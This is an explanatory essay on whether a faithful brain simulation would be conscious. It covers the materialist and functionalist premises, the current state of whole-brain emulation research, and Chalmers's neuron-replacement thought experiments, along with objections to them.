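# Would a Simulated Human Brain Be Conscious? The Argument and Its Materialist Premise

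## The question and the argument in outline

Some philosophers and scientists hold that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a human brain would have experiences of its own. Nobody has built such a simulation. The claim covers two cases. In the first, a computer runs a faithful simulation of a particular person's brain, meaning a model that reproduces the brain's activity step by step, in all the detail that affects thought and behaviour. In the second, a hand-run simulation, thousands of people do the same calculations by following written rules and passing their results to one another by radio, signs or paper. They need not know what the numbers represent. On this view, if the original person would have had a headache at a given point, then something has a headache when either simulation reaches that point, and it is neither the computer's owner nor any member of the crowd.

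The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends the first form, that a good enough computer simulation of a conscious system would be conscious and have the same sorts of conscious states as the original. He is more guarded about the second. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he finds it far from obvious why a suitably organised population could not produce experience, given that a mass of neurons does.

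The answer matters because if simulated brains can suffer, they can be harmed, perhaps in very large numbers, since people could copy the software and run it fast. It also matters to anyone who hopes to outlive their body as a simulation made from a scan of their brain. If the simulation felt nothing, the person would arguably not have survived. Whether a conscious simulation would be the same person is a further question.

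### Having experiences and seeming to have them

The word "consciousness" has several uses, and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, identifies the relevant one by example. Pinching the back of the hand produces a sting. Humming a tune silently, being thirsty and remembering a recent fright are also episodes that a person undergoes and, in some sense, feels. Other mental processes and states are not felt, such as the early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina, or a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red when they are not thinking about pomegranates. There is something it is like to be in the first kind of state, but not the second. To be conscious, in the sense used here, is to have experiences. Philosophers often call this "phenomenal consciousness", and they call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a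 headache feels, qualia. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient.

The word "consciousness" is often used for two other things, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sets aside. A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. It has self-consciousness when it is aware of itself as a subject. Even if a system has a good deal of either, it might still be an open question whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

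Intelligence is also distinct from consciousness. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016, but as Schwitzgebel remarks, few people think it is conscious. Chalmers argues that someone who knew a system's complete physical structure might be able to work out everything about its behaviour and functioning, and so whether it was intelligent. That person still does not seem able to work out what the system's experience is like, or whether it has any, and no instrument measures experience directly.

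Behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness because people can fake or hide pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard examples of a skilled actor who winces and groans on cue while feeling fine, and a person with enough motive to hide excruciating pain. At the extreme, patients with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but can show none of the usual signs.

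That leaves self-report, which is usually the best evidence anyone has about another person's experience, but its value depends on what produces the report. A doll that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on does not intend to greet anybody. Schwitzgebel argues more generally that when designers build a thing to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness for an audience, we can no longer infer consciousness from those signs in the usual way, although they do not show that the thing lacks it. He thinks this applies to language models trained to reproduce patterns in human text. It does not directly apply to a faithful brain simulation, whose makers would copy the brain's inner workings without designing what it says.

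Still, what the simulation said could not settle the question. A respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, explained why. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by the definition of "faithful", go on expressing enthusiasm, and an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would presumably be upset to learn what it was. So if the original person would say "of course I'm conscious", the simulation would say so too, whether or not it was conscious. People on opposite sides of this debate can therefore agree on every observation of the finished system and still disagree about whether it is conscious or only behaves as if it were.

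### Simulation, organisation, materialism, functionalism

A simulation, in the broad sense, is a model whose changes correspond to changes in something else. In a climate model, a computer stores and updates numbers that scientists read as pressure, temperature and wind. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, stress that the numbers represent a storm because people interpret them that way. They reserve the word "implementation" for a stronger relation, in which a physical system's own states change as the computation requires and would still have done so if the inputs had been different. A film of a chess computer's screen shows the right positions in the right order, but it does not implement a chess program, because a different move by the opponent could not change the next frame.

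The relevant kind of brain simulation, which many writers call whole brain emulation, has to do its calculations in this stronger sense. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, uses the term for computer systems that mimic the internal causal dynamics of a brain at the relevant level of detail, which requires more than producing the right answers to questions.

The simulation is supposed to share the brain's functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. In his 1995 paper, Chalmers says that specifying a functional organisation requires only a number of components, a number of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states. Suppose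 one house has a thermostat that closes a switch when the room gets cold, and a boiler that lights when the switch closes. In the house next door, one brother watches a thermometer and shouts when the room gets cold, and the other lights the stove when he hears the shout. Described as two components with two states each, the houses have the same organisation. At a finer level they differ, because a brother has states, such as boredom, that a thermostat or boiler lacks.

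Any claim that two systems share an organisation must therefore include the level of detail, or grain. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough for the brain. A functional duplicate of a person has the same organisation at that grain and is in corresponding states at corresponding times. Without the condition about states, a sleeping twin might count as a duplicate of someone who is awake, although the two plainly do not share their experiences.

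Materialism, which many philosophers call physicalism, is the view that physical facts fix everything about the mind, and that the mind is nothing over and above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates the view with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a gap at each point, and two such pictures could not differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Materialists think that a headache is related to the physical world in roughly the way the symmetry is related to the dots.

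This leaves open which physical facts determine mental states, and functionalism is one answer. Functionalists hold that having the right functional organisation is enough for a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap, whether it is a spring on a board or a bucket with a ramp. On a functionalist account, pain is, very roughly, whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. In humans a state of neurons plays this role, but a state of something other than neurons might play it in another system.

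Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* relies on an assumption of this kind under the name "substrate-independence". A functionalist can reject this view because, as Chandaria and colleagues note, the function of pain might include effects on hormones and bodily regulation that are more than data processing.

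### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place the argument is short. It starts from a person who is conscious.

1. What happens physically in the person's brain fixes what the person experiences.
2. It is possible in principle to calculate what happens there, in all the detail that matters.
3. What matters for experience is the pattern of causes and effects, and the material makes no difference.
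4. A running simulation really has that pattern. So the simulation is conscious.
5. Who or what does the running makes no difference. So the hand-run simulation is conscious too.

Step 1 is the materialist premise, but some who accept the conclusion, including Chalmers, need only a weaker reading of "fixes". Chalmers thinks that experience is something more than physical processes, but that laws of nature tie it to them.

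Step 2 is the claim that a computer could faithfully simulate a brain. By itself, it has no bearing on whether anybody feels anything. Chalmers concedes that if some part of the brain works in a way that no computation can reproduce, no program could be a functional duplicate of a person. Steps 3 and 4 would then have nothing to apply to. He assumes that such duplicates are possible so that he can ask his main question, whether they would be conscious.

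The argument therefore rests mainly on steps 3 and 4. They are harder to defend together than they look, because "pattern" has to mean the same thing in both. If it means only the overall relation between the system's inputs and outputs, step 4 is easy to satisfy. But a gigantic table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs would satisfy it too, which makes step 3 hard to believe. If the pattern instead includes every causal influence of every molecule in the brain, step 3 is nearly uncontroversial, since hardly anything about the brain has been left out, but it is doubtful that the circuits of an ordinary computer have such a pattern. A defender of the argument needs an intermediate level of detail, fine enough to include everything experience depends on and coarse enough for a simulation to reproduce. Chalmers proposes the level that fixes behavioural dispositions, which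 is probably the level of neurons.

Kanai and Ma reject the input–output reading for the reason just given. They require the simulation to match the brain's internal mechanisms as well, so that interfering with a part of the simulation has the same consequences as interfering with the corresponding part of the brain. They conclude that if consciousness depends on organisation in this sense, then any system with that organisation is conscious in the same way, and calling it a simulation is no argument to the contrary. Anyone who denies that it is conscious has to say which relevant piece of organisation is missing. They do not claim that every brain simulation would meet this requirement, or that any existing computer does.

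According to Chandaria and colleagues, computational functionalism rests on three claims, two of which correspond to steps in the argument. One is that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable, which is step 2. Another is that a simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on, which amounts to step 4 with step 3 taken for granted. The third, that the simulation is tractable on hardware that could physically exist, has no counterpart in the list. The argument is about what would be true of a faithful simulation, even one carried out far too slowly to be practical by a crowd with pencils.

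Step 5 may look like the strangest part of the argument, but it follows from steps 3 and 4. Step 4 covers any running simulation, meaning one in which each state brings about the next according to the rules. A voltage in one circuit changing a voltage in another meets this condition, and so does a number on one person's sheet leading another person to write down a different number. If the crowd's work has the pattern, step 3 rules out the objection that its parts are people rather than transistors. Chalmers's specification of an organisation also leaves out the size of the components and the time each change takes. Someone who accepts that the computer would be conscious but rejects the same conclusion about the crowd must therefore either find a difference in the pattern, which means denying step 4 for the crowd, or concede that the material matters and give up step 3. Conversely, a reader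 who is certain that the crowd as a whole would feel nothing has a reason to doubt step 3 or step 4, and hence the version of the argument with the computer.

The main objections can be grouped by the step they dispute. People who believe in an immaterial soul reject step 1. Property dualists also reject it, unless they read it in Chalmers's weaker way, because they think experience is a further feature of the world, tied to physical processes by laws but not reducible to them. Panpsychists, who think some form of experience is a basic feature of matter, may dispute step 1 or step 3, depending on how they think small experiences make up large ones. The physicist Roger Penrose denies step 2, arguing that consciousness depends on physical processes no computer can reproduce. Biological naturalists deny step 3 because they think consciousness is a physical product of living or brain-like processes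 and that computation alone does not produce it. The familiar remark that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is usually an objection to step 4.

Proponents of integrated information theory deny either step 3 or step 4, depending on what "pattern" means. They identify consciousness with the integrated causal power of a physical system, whatever the system computes, and they argue that a computer could match a brain's functions exactly and still lack the brain's causal structure. If "pattern" means the machine's physical causal structure, they deny step 4. If it means the function the machine carries out, they accept step 4 and deny step 3.

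## Whether a brain can be simulated faithfully

Step 2 of the argument is that someone could in principle calculate what happens in a person's brain, in all the detail that affects thought and behaviour. This could be true even if no machine could finish the calculation in a useful time. Step 4 covers whether the running simulation would keep the organisation the mind depends on.

Imitating what a person says is not enough for step 2. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

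### Levels of detail

According to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, simulating a brain requires a list of its parts, the state of each part, and rules for how each part's state changes in response to the others. It does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. The computer stores the states as numbers, applies the rules to calculate the states a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeats. If a brain's neurons fire in rhythm because of how they are connected, the simulated neurons will do the same, even though nobody has programmed a rhythm.

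What counts as a part depends on the level of detail. A coarse model tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. A spiking model has a unit for each neuron, which adds up incoming signals and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. It also has a strength for each synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another. An electrical model divides each neuron into short segments and calculates the voltage in each one, along with the state of its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. This can matter because a neuron's branches do some processing before a signal reaches the cell body. Still more detailed models would track the concentrations of chemicals, then proteins and gene activity, and finally single molecules.

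In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at each level. Their figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second (2008 estimate) |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes and synapse strengths | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² |
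| The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| The above, plus the states and locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The least detailed simulation has 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation a hundred times a second, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The most detailed has 10²⁵ molecules, each needing a thousand operations 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴³ operations per second.

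Zanichelli and colleagues did not narrow this range, because the necessary level of detail is still unknown, but they estimated the computing resources needed for two models. The simpler one uses basic spiking neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five electrical segments, whereas the 2008 figure for that level assumed about ten thousand. They concluded that even the five-segment model of a human brain should be within reach of the largest computer clusters built for AI, such as xAI's Colossus, which with 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. In practice, memory and the speed at which chips exchange data would limit such a simulation before calculating power did. Both models omit neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond) and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also omit lasting changes in synapses,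 so neither could form new memories.

A simulated brain would also need something to sense and move. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. They estimate that a convincing simulated environment would require several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what even a spiking model of the brain would need.

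### Why nobody knows which level is enough

A simulation can ignore small-scale detail only if larger-scale behaviour does not depend on it, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Digital computers meet this condition because the exact current in a wire makes no difference as long as it registers as the right 0 or 1. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies alter large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too. The brain might have scale separation at the level of neurons, or only at the level of chemical concentrations or lower. Experimenters can influence an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, which is some reason for caution about the higher levels.

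Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and most thought a brain emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry of small molecules. Two expected a coarser model to be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the question as unresolved. They listed glia, neuromodulators, particular proteins and direct electrical junctions between neurons among the features whose importance nobody has established.

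It is hard to find out how much detail a simulation needs by building a model at one level, comparing it with real tissue, and adding detail if the two behave differently. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Even a perfect wiring map does not show how strongly each synapse acts. Two synapses that look alike under an electron microscope can behave differently, because their effect depends on which receptor molecules they contain, how these are arranged, and the state of the rest of the cell. Nor can researchers work out the strengths from recordings of brain activity, since many different combinations of strengths would produce the same recording. So when a model fails, they often cannot tell whether it is too coarse or has the wrong numbers in it.

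Kording and colleagues propose to get the numbers by machine learning. Researchers would disturb a piece of tissue in controlled ways, record how it responds, and then image the same piece with its molecules labelled. With enough pairs of recordings and images, a model could learn to predict the electrical behaviour from the image. They suggest trying this first on the retina or on a small worm, and say that if the method fails on the retina, the research program fails. The paired data the method would need do not yet exist.

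Step 2 requires only that a simulation get thought and behaviour right, and these questions are about how much detail that takes. Some materialists hold that chemistry matters for experience itself, whatever its effect on behaviour. Their argument is relevant to step 3.

Step 2 could be true even if there is no convenient level of detail at which to simulate the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom say that, given materialism or something like it, simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. No foreseeable machine could run that simulation, but step 2 only claims that a simulation is possible in principle. Step 4 would then be harder to defend, because an ordinary computer is unlikely to share the organisation of the brain's molecules.

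### Could the brain do something uncomputable?

All of this assumes that some computer program could, given enough time, work out what the brain will do. Penrose denies this. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of formal rules that can prove ordinary facts of arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. He infers that the mathematician's understanding cannot be a matter of following those rules and, since the same reasoning applies to any other set of rules, cannot be a computation at all. He concludes that the brain must use some uncomputable process, which he looks for in undiscovered physics of how quantum states collapse.

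The usual reply is that the unprovable statement is true only if the rules are consistent, so a mathematician can see that it is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Even if a mathematician's brain follows some vast set of rules, nobody knows those rules, and nobody could tell by inspection that they never lead to a contradiction. Real mathematicians do contradict themselves. Penrose answers that they can recognise and correct such mistakes, so his argument should be judged by what they could come to know in principle. But then the argument is about an ideal mathematician, while step 2 requires a simulation of an actual brain, mistakes included. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that impossible.

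Nobody has produced a clear example of a human ability that no computer program could match. Such an example would be much better evidence for Penrose, and Sandberg and Bostrom agree that it would rule out emulation by an ordinary computer.

Ordinary quantum effects would not make the brain uncomputable, because an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum system does if it has enough time and memory. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist who has worked with Penrose, suggests that quantum computation takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains about 10¹⁶ of them. If each held one quantum bit and they all worked as a single system, an ordinary computer would have to be about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ in size to simulate them. The simulation would be infeasible in practice without a quantum computer, but still possible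 in principle. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list uncomputability and quantum properties as separate objections, the first about which problems a machine can solve and the second about its physical make-up.

There is also little sign that the brain works this way. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Sandberg and Bostrom cite, estimated that the relevant quantum states would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect the firing of neurons. Supporters of the theory reply that the brain may have some way of protecting these states.

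### Continuous quantities, noise and chaos

A more common objection is that voltages and concentrations vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round them. The rounding can be as fine as anyone likes. If a program uses 16 binary digits for a voltage that ranges over 100 millivolts, neighbouring values are about 1.5 microvolts apart. The background noise in electrical recordings from the brain is tens of microvolts, so the brain could hardly depend on differences that small. In theory, a machine with infinitely precise quantities could do things no digital computer can, but noise rules out that kind of precision in a brain. Campero and colleagues describe another version of the objection, in which a digital machine could match the results of an analog process without carrying out the same process. Someone who argues this way accepts step 2 and disputes step 4.

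Rounding errors do cause one problem, which is that a simulation, however good, would sooner or later do something that the original person did not. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so the brain very probably is too. Tiny differences grow in a chaotic system, which is why weather forecasts fail after a week or two.

The same is true of the brain itself. Synapses are unreliable, and some events in them depend on the random movements of a few molecules. If a person could live through the same morning twice, with those molecules moving slightly differently, the two mornings would probably diverge, but both would be possible for that brain. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original, given the same noise, and that its errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. A random number generator can supply the noise unless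 the brain's noise contains some hidden pattern that matters, and there is no evidence that it does.

This slightly changes the argument's conclusion. If the simulation is conscious, it has experiences the person could have had, but not necessarily the ones the person goes on to have. If a thought experiment needs an exact match, we can suppose that the same random events happen in the brain and the simulation.

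### Brain simulation in late 2026

Nobody has yet simulated any animal's brain faithfully, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and models now reproduce some of its basic behaviours in a simulated body. But when Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models of several species on ten measures, none scored highly on all of them.

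The fruit fly has received the most attention this year. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have joined a complete brain emulation to a body. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, taken from an electron-microscope map of an adult female's brain. It uses the simplest kind of spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron is a single voltage that rises with input, leaks away over time, and resets after a spike. The body is an existing model with 87 joints, run in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds the program sends sensory signals from the body to the brain model and returns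 the brain model's output to the body.

In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, then walks on and eats. The brain model does less of this than a viewer might think. The program reads only a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and uses their activity to control steering, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate software, trained to imitate how real flies walk, moves the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine, and says that the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The visual system is connected but hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, and so is any ability to learn.

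Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has copied a brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies very realistically under the control of an artificial neural network. The network learned from recordings of how real flies move and was not copied from a fly's brain. Better evidence for the wiring-based approach comes from the model that Eon Systems built on, which Philip Shiu and others published in 2024. That model had no body, but it predicted which neurons would respond in feeding and grooming. Shiu is a member of the Eon team, holds equity in the company, and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation.

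The Eon model leaves out the fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and sends the legs their detailed instructions. In September 2026 a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published the wiring of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, in the journal *Cell*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on a business site, gives totals of 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections. This fills a large gap in the anatomy, but a wiring map doesn't establish how strongly each connection acts, the problem that Kording and colleagues describe.

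Simulations of mammal brains have reached a much larger scale than maps of them. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on 11.2 million processor cores of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier human-scale model had the same number of neurons and about half as many synapses. The largest simulation of a mouse's cortex that they mention has only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but its neurons are more detailed.

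The human-scale model is not a copy of anyone's brain. Its wiring comes from MRI scans, which typically show nothing much smaller than a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. To save memory, the program generates synapses by formula as needed instead of storing them. A 2005 simulation of 100 billion neurons, which took 50 days to calculate one second of activity, used the same kind of shortcut, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged it ill suited to brain emulation for that reason. A person's synapses depend partly on what that person has learned, and no general formula will reproduce them. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

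These results give step 2 modest support. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a simulation at the level of spikes, and the fly models are evidence that wiring and very simple neurons can explain much of a few behaviours. So far there is no evidence of a brain process that a computer could not calculate. However, nobody has been able to check a whole-brain model against a living brain neuron by neuron, because no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

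None of this is evidence about whether a simulated fly or person would feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom list a separate criterion of success, that the simulation has the original's experiences, but they don't examine it.

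## Replacing neurons one at a time

Step 3 of the argument is that experience depends on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, not on what the system is made of. The best-known argument for this step is based on a thought experiment about what would happen to a person's experience if surgeons replaced the neurons in their brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that did the same jobs. Several philosophers had discussed such operations before Chalmers used them in 1995 to defend what he calls the principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality.

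The components, states and rules of dependence that make up a functional organisation fit into a short formula. If there are n components and sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t, each component has a rule of the form

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), s₂(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

where x(t) is the input from outside. Further rules give the system's outputs. None of the rules mentions a material. A neuron can fill place i, and so can a chip, provided that the chip has enough distinct states and moves between them as fᵢ requires.

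The principle could be false in two ways. A functional duplicate of a person might have no experiences, which philosophers call absent qualia. Or it might have different experiences, which they call inverted qualia. For example, a ripe tomato might look to the duplicate the way a clear sky looks to the original person. Chalmers thinks intuitions about such duplicates lead to a stand-off, because one side finds it absurd that chips could feel anything and the other finds it no more absurd than that neurons could. He hopes to break the stand-off by looking at cases between the original person and the duplicate.

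### Fading qualia

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that absent qualia are possible and that someone could build a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, that feels nothing. He imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. In the same situation, Robot would cheer at the same moments and complain of a headache, but would experience none of it.

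In this thought experiment, surgeons turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip calculates how the neuron would have responded, and other converters produce that response. The neighbouring neurons therefore receive exactly the signals the original neuron would have sent. The surgeons then replace an adjacent neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without converters between them. The silicon region grows, with converters only at its edge, until no neurons are left. If glia also affect the brain's processing, the surgeons replace those too. The functional organisation is the same at every stage, so the behaviour is too.

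Chalmers is conscious at the start. His experience must last through the whole series of replacements, stop suddenly at one of them, or fade out along the way. If Robot feels nothing, Chalmers's experience must have stopped suddenly or faded out.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is very unlikely to stop suddenly. If it did, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a rich field of experience, and surgeons could switch the experience off and on by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. They could also replace the neuron in smaller pieces, until the whole experience depended on a few molecules. Any threshold, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would be arbitrary, and no known fundamental law has such a jump.

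If experience fades instead, there must be someone like Joe, who is halfway along the series. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Chalmers look the same to him. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a slight headache. But Joe has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgements depend on how a brain functions, he also sincerely judges that the colours are vivid, so he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

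Experience fades in ordinary life too, as when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and a drowsy person does not usually believe they are wide awake. A dog probably experiences colour less richly than a human and is correspondingly worse at telling colours apart, whereas Joe can still distinguish every shade. Chalmers finds it less troubling that Robot's reports would be false, because in a sense nobody would be there to be mistaken. But Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, and in every familiar case such a being can judge its own experiences more or less correctly. Chalmers concludes that experience would most likely not fade at all, and that Robot would therefore be conscious.

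Not everyone regards fading as absurd. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that fading follows from the position of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the argument about Joe succeeds, the chips might produce experiences of a different kind. Suppose red things look blue to the finished duplicate and purple to someone halfway along the series. The halfway person would not be badly wrong about anything. His experiences would be as vivid as he thought, and he would be right that red and yellow things look different to him.

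Chalmers therefore changes the experiment by dividing the replacement into ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. If every step made a difference too small to notice, ten of them could not add up to the difference between red and blue. So at least one step must change the experience enough that a person who had both experiences would notice, even though the brains before and after that step differ in at most a tenth of their parts.

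In this example, the brain before this step is Chalmers's own, and the brain after it belongs to Bill, who has chips in one small region and sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup for the corresponding neurons. The circuit receives the same inputs as the neurons, so its state changes along with theirs, but at first it affects nothing. A switch disconnects the neurons' outputs and connects the circuit's outputs instead.

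Chalmers looks at an apple and sees red. When somebody flips the switch, his working brain becomes just like Bill's, so he should see blue. When they flip it back, he should see red again. The colour would change back and forth without his noticing. The rest of his brain gets the same signals whichever way the switch is set, so he would not flinch, hesitate or think that the apple had changed colour.

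Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is large, immediate and in full view. He adds that if experience depended on physical details that make no difference to function, everyone's qualia might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in a neuron change constantly while it keeps doing the same job. Someone who thinks biochemistry matters can reply that replacing a molecule with another of the same kind preserves the biochemistry, while replacing a neuron with a chip does not. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw a line between these two kinds of replacement.

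The switch argument also works against absent qualia, because some step between vivid experience and none must make a noticeable difference. In 1995 Chalmers thought this was the stronger of his two arguments. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers has since come to prefer the fading argument.

Chalmers admits some loopholes in the argument. A switch that replaced half the brain might arguably create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change, so the steps have to be fairly small. But then very slight differences, such as between one dark red and another slightly darker, could go unnoticed. The argument is also harder to apply to a hand-run simulation, which would be enormously slower than a brain, because a very slow circuit cannot stand in for neurons running at normal speed. Surgeons could do the experiment on a slowed-down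 brain, but that leaves open whether slowing the brain down had changed the experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed made a difference when nothing else about the material did.

Chalmers does not offer either argument as a proof. An opponent can accept that people like Joe are possible, or that colours could dance unnoticed, but Chalmers argues that this is a bigger concession than they might have expected. He grants that a duplicate without experience is conceivable, as is a world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false. He argues only that, under the actual laws of nature, the right organisation always comes with experience. This conclusion is compatible with materialism, which he himself rejects.

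### Could experience end without fading?

Chalmers allows that experience might in principle fade to nothing by small degrees as neurons are replaced, but he rejects this possibility because someone along the way would be so badly mistaken about their own experience. His argument therefore avoids the error in the ancient puzzle of the heap, which the replacement series resembles. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers would have made the same error if he had argued that Robot must be conscious because one neuron can never make the difference between being conscious and not.

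His case against a sudden stop is more open to challenge. It assumes that a tiny physical change cannot wipe out a vivid experience, which Sebastián and Martínez (2024) deny in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. Many systems settle into a stable state, and a stable state can disappear when an underlying quantity changes very slightly. In their example, which Mogensen sets out, the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness is steady when this rate is zero, which happens when H = 0 or L + H² − H⁴ = 0. The second equation has no solution if L is below −1/4. As L falls from 0 to −1/4, the stable nonzero level of vividness declines from 1 to about 0.7. If L falls any further, that level disappears and vividness drops to zero.

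Chalmers considered systems of this general kind in 1995 and replied that the quantity still passes through every value on its way down, so experience would fade. Mogensen makes the same point and adds that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Their example would still help an opponent if the drop were quick, because experience would then be faint only for a moment and nobody would spend a whole basketball game in Joe's condition. However, the equation alone does not determine how quick the drop would be.

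Mogensen also questions whether it would be so bizarre for experience to blink on and off. There is some evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would expect people not to notice the gaps, because they wouldn't be conscious during them.

Mogensen's own response to the argument relies on vagueness. Suppose that the vivid experience of the game simply is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O. The overall pattern stays the same throughout the replacement, but it counts less and less clearly as *brain* activity, and no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. He compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze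 statue of anybody else. Likewise, for someone midway through the replacement, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely does not have a fainter one. So nobody in the series is definitely conscious and also wrong about what he is experiencing.

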